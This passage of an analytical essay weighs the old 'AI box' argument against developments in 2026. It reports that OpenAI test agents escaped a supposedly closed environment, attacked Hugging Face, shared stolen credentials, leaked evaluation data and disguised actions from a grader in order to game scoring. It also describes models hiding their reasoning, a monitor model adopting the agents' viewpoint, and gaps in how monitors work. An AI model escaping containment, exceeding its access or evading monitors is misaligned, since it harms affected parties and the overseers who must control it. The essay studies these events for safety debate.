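Governments have repeated the promise. Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion* (2025) reported on American supercomputers that are supposed to turn most cancers from "death sentences" into "manageable conditions" within eight years. In an interview for Center for Humane Technology, its co-founder Tristan Harris says that in arguments about risk, the promise of a cure implies that anyone who wants to slow AI down is "essentially letting people die". He recalls encountering this hope at a US Senate forum on AI, among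 people whose relatives had had cancer. Hippke and Learned's guard with the dying daughter was in a similar position, except that an AI was also speaking to him at night.

Javorsky, whom Harris was interviewing, objects that the promise diverts money from research that would save more lives. By her figures, companies will spend more than $540 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 75 times the $7.2 billion budget of America's National Cancer Institute. But most of the $540 billion comes from investors who expect to profit from selling AI, and they probably would not otherwise have spent it on cancer research.

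In June 2026, the magazine The Argument published a live debate held in San Francisco on whether AI can cure cancer. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Demsas (2026) found that executives mean very different things by "curing cancer." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has in mind tools such as AlphaFold, which speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a man who used ChatGPT to help find a personalized treatment for his dog's cancer. Amodei is counting on AI to build better AI until it can solve nearly everything.

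Only the last of these resembles the AI in the box. AlphaFold can't plead for anything, so it doesn't need a gatekeeper. But a listener who hears that AI is already helping cancer patients may take this as evidence that a superintelligence would cure them, and Javorsky complains about this inference. The successes cited mostly come from small, specialized models trained on carefully chosen data, and they offer little evidence about whether anyone needs to build a general and much more dangerous machine.

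Jerusalem Demsas, who was more hopeful, argued that AI's skill at finding patterns could help doctors catch tumours early. The five-year survival rate for breast cancer is close to 100 per cent if it hasn't spread and about 33 per cent if it has spread widely, so earlier detection might save many lives without new drugs. Her colleague Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform much else, was sceptical about cancer. She said language models do best at tasks where somebody can check the answer, which isn't possible for many tasks in cancer research. According to Slow Boring, she expects people to go on curing cancer at about the same rate as in the last 40 years.

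A listener learns nothing about the AI's goals when an executive makes the offer. A gatekeeper who hears it from the AI can at least ask whether a misaligned AI would be more likely to make it. Amodei and Altman would presumably promise the same cures whether or not their future models turned out to be aligned, because they can't yet know. They may be sincere, but they also run companies that need investors and customers, and Amodei admits in his essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI.

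Slow Boring also repeats Piper's joke that Claude itself might advise against the most ambitious version of the plan if somebody asked it to build God to cure cancer.

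## Which parts of the scenario still apply

Companies have connected their public models to the internet, but they still confine AI in a few ways. They reserve their strongest models for their own staff or chosen customers, test new models in closed environments, and build agents that need the user's approval before doing anything sensitive. These restrictions work a little like the box in the original scenario, and each can be lifted by someone with the authority to do so.

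### Today's boxes and their gatekeepers

| Arrangement | Who can open it | What they gain | Whether they can close it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that only staff can use | Executives, or anyone who leaks or steals its parameters | Revenue and customers, or something to sell | Yes, while it runs only on the company's servers; no, once its parameters are out |
| A model for selected customers | Executives, who can add customers; customers, who can connect it to their own systems | Income; help with difficult work | The company can cut customers off, but can't undo what they did with the answers |
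| A closed test environment | Engineers who set it up, or a model that finds a flaw | More realistic tests and less work; for the model, perhaps a better score | Usually, once somebody notices |
| An agent that asks for approval | Its user | A finished task | The user can withdraw access, but can't recall an email |

Open-weight models are missing from the table because nobody guards them or can withdraw them.

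Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. People at both companies have debated whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

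A model that never leaves the company would resemble the AI in Brian Atkins's 1998 scenario, which a secretive firm builds to beat its rivals and keeps in a locked building. But staff would still act on what the model told them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other people can check a proof more easily than a model's advice on how to train its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

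Executives are an odd choice of gatekeeper because their job includes earning a return on the model. Stuart Armstrong compared guarding an oracle to guarding a bank, which can hire guards who don't care much about money. An AI company can't easily choose its chief executive that way. Some employees told Mills they fear executives will put profits first. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even when doing so was costly.

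Companies could also compromise by keeping a model to themselves and selling access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. A drug company could ask about a tumour without having the model's parameters. If the product only answered questions, it would be close to an oracle AI. But if the drug company connected the product to an automated laboratory, that would open the box further, and the model's maker might not know.

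Users who approve an agent's actions are by far the most numerous gatekeepers, and they have the least training. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 20 times a day, 250 days a year, one request in 1,000 would do harm, and the user catches 90% of the harmful ones. That user lets a harmful action through about once every two years, which may be tolerable. A million such users would let through about 500,000 a year. Most of these would probably be small mistakes, and the company could correct the agent once it noticed a pattern, but no single user could see one.

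### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI agents got onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be closed, and in July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack and coordinated on a message board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

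The agents had much the same reason to get out as the AI in Babcock and colleagues' Mario example, which leaves its game in search of a higher score. Many of them had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed a grader would check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. They were wrong about the grader, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the effort did not raise their scores. An AI can therefore have a motive to escape without being a superintelligence or wanting freedom, and even when escaping doesn't help it.

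OpenAI once closed the box without realizing what the agents inside had been doing. In early July its security staff responded to an outage by blocking one of the agents' routes and rebuilding the affected system, which also wiped the agents' message board. Another team had noticed some of the agents' messages in late May, but the people in charge of the response did not understand their significance. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

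The second attempt worked better. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after an alert about activity on its own network. OpenAI could stop the tests because the agents were running on computers it controlled. By then, though, some agents had copied private evaluation data to a public page, and stopping them could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had read it.

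OpenAI then quarantined the research model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so no one could use it even to find out why it had misbehaved. This is about as close as anyone has come to the safe but useless AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined under a dozen metres of concrete.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI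 laboratory has identified.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as losing control or how many tests OpenAI ran. If it is right, though, the July attack was not an isolated event. Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI control its AI better, a different role for the courts than Billy Brown imagined in 1998, when he suggested that an AI might win its freedom in one.

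Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a human mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes four cases to tests that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. Some of the models then attacked real targets. Nobody had released them deliberately, and by this account they had not set out to escape.

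### Whether anyone was persuaded

The old argument was that an AI would talk a person into giving it access. In their account of the July attack, Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which an agent did this. One agent suggested sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get past security. The agent that objected did not apply the same restraint to computers, since it had found leaked login details for Hugging Face and posted them for the others to use.

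Some agents did ask for access through ordinary channels, applying to see private datasets on Hugging Face, and got a few approvals. One agent applied through a particular stolen account because the account looked well established and so more likely to be approved. Software may have granted some of these requests automatically. If a person approved any, that person was a gatekeeper without knowing it, much closer to the manager who approves her agent's rush order than to a guard who hears about a cure for his daughter. The AI had offered that person nothing and made no argument.

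Models sometimes try to influence people. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic lists "steering a human coworker" among the ways an agent may pursue its own aims against a user's instructions, and "coaching a human proxy" among the behaviours it wants developers to measure. Neither amounts to persuading someone to release an AI, but a gatekeeper's role is similar to a human coworker's.

The July agents were much better at persuading one another. One had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own chances were already spoiled and that the results would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the group, and apparently went ahead. This appeal has the same structure as the offer of a cure, in which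 one gatekeeper's caution keeps many others from getting something they badly need.

AI now does much of the guarding. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, far more than three investigators could read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught any. A monitor like this may accept another AI's account of why it needed more access, even though it has no sick daughter.

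A simpler monitor may be harder to persuade. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss an attempt, but the AI can't bargain with it. The AI also can't wait until a human is tired to make its appeal, because the task has ended by the time anyone is alerted.

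Monitors of both kinds depend on what they can see. In the July attack, about 7 per cent of the agents disguised some of their actions in the records. However, the investigators found only small tests of the technique, and the disguises were meant to fool the automatic grader rather than people. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story. These reports support the concealment premise better than anything people on the mailing lists had in 1998, because they describe real models rather than guesses about what a clever one might do.

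### Handing over decisions on purpose

People may also give AI more power because they think it will use that power well. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that people would be foolish, and perhaps wrong, to withhold control from an AI that had proved better than they are at curing diseases and averting disasters.

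Mills also described an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up the future Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A god that rules is not boxed in Vinge's or Yudkowsky's sense, because the people outside would be carrying out its decisions.

This case for a handover is better than the usual offer of a cure in one respect, because people would see the cures first. Supporters compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. But a car's past journeys are much like its next one, whereas an AI given new authority can do things it has never been able to do before. A long record of cures is also much better evidence of an AI's medical ability than of its aims, since a misaligned AI might supply real cures to gain power.

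Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. But Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that not all of them welcomed it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and that he distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car, writing software or designing a cancer drug. For such tasks, he said, more freedom for AI is often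 "clearly desirable" and "will save a lot of lives" (*Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, Ya Libnan, 2026).

Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it doesn't remove the danger in the box argument. The gatekeeper gives the AI an internet connection so that it can finish work on a cancer drug, which is a task rather than a role in government. If the AI is misaligned and capable enough, that connection may be all it needs. The distinction helps more if people also limit what the AI can access during the task. Amodei accepts some limits, and says it may make sense to slow or stop certain uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

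He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. He has a point. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", yet OpenAI sells agents that work while their users sleep. Anthropic sells agents too. The executives disagree more about how to describe where these products lead than about what to build.

In a September speech to the United Nations Security Council, Altman had also called for human control and international oversight of powerful AI, according to Castro. International oversight would make governments gatekeepers too, which could help with the company executives' conflict of interest.

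Those governments would also need to decide what counts as control. Suppose thousands of hospitals relied on an AI to choose and adjust cancer treatments. A minister might have the legal right to switch it off but never dare to, because patients would die within days. Armstrong foresaw in 2013 that people might depend on an oracle too much to turn it off. To keep real control, a government would have to make sure that hospitals could still manage without the AI, and pay for that every year, even when nothing went wrong.

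### Obsolete, confirmed or untested

People can reasonably draw three different conclusions about the old argument. One is that it is obsolete because nothing is boxed any more. It was a warning to people who planned to rely on a box, but companies connected their models to tools without waiting for an AI to ask. Telling a company that its AI may plead for internet access is of little use if the AI had a browser at launch.

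The case for dismissing the scenario was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. If OpenAI or Anthropic decides that a model is too dangerous ever to release, its staff will have to keep refusing, perhaps for years. Investors will want the revenue, and patients may hear that the model has ideas about their disease. OpenAI's users campaigned hard to keep GPT-4o available, and a model that might cure a disease could face more pressure for its release.

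Other people think the July attack confirmed the argument in a stronger form, because the agents escaped without having to persuade anyone. The argument's conclusion is that a box can't replace making an AI's goals safe. Agents well short of superintelligence got out of a box that their keepers believed was closed, and a more capable AI could use the same methods and also try to persuade its keepers. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that readers of LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI, would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose".

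But a technical escape is weak evidence of what a determined gatekeeper would do if the box had no flaws. OpenAI's box had several, and the company was running the tests with reduced safeguards. In its own recent tests, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its test environment to reach outside resources, although models did exploit mistakes people had made in setting it up. The attack also ended with the agents locked out, so it doesn't confirm that a release is irreversible. The attack is better evidence for the argument's conclusion than for its premise about persuasion.

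The third view is that nobody has tested the argument, because no misaligned superintelligence exists. Mills reports that even the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. The agent that vetoed the email in July did so on ethical grounds, so nobody learned whether the dataset's owner would have said yes. A real test would need an AI that was far more persuasive than any human, wanted to get out, and could not escape through a software flaw instead.

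This view is correct, but it gives a laboratory little guidance for the meantime. One researcher told Mills that AIs smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, the keepers may not know that the test has taken place. In July, OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing only through an alert from its own systems, even though the agents had hardly tried to hide it from people.
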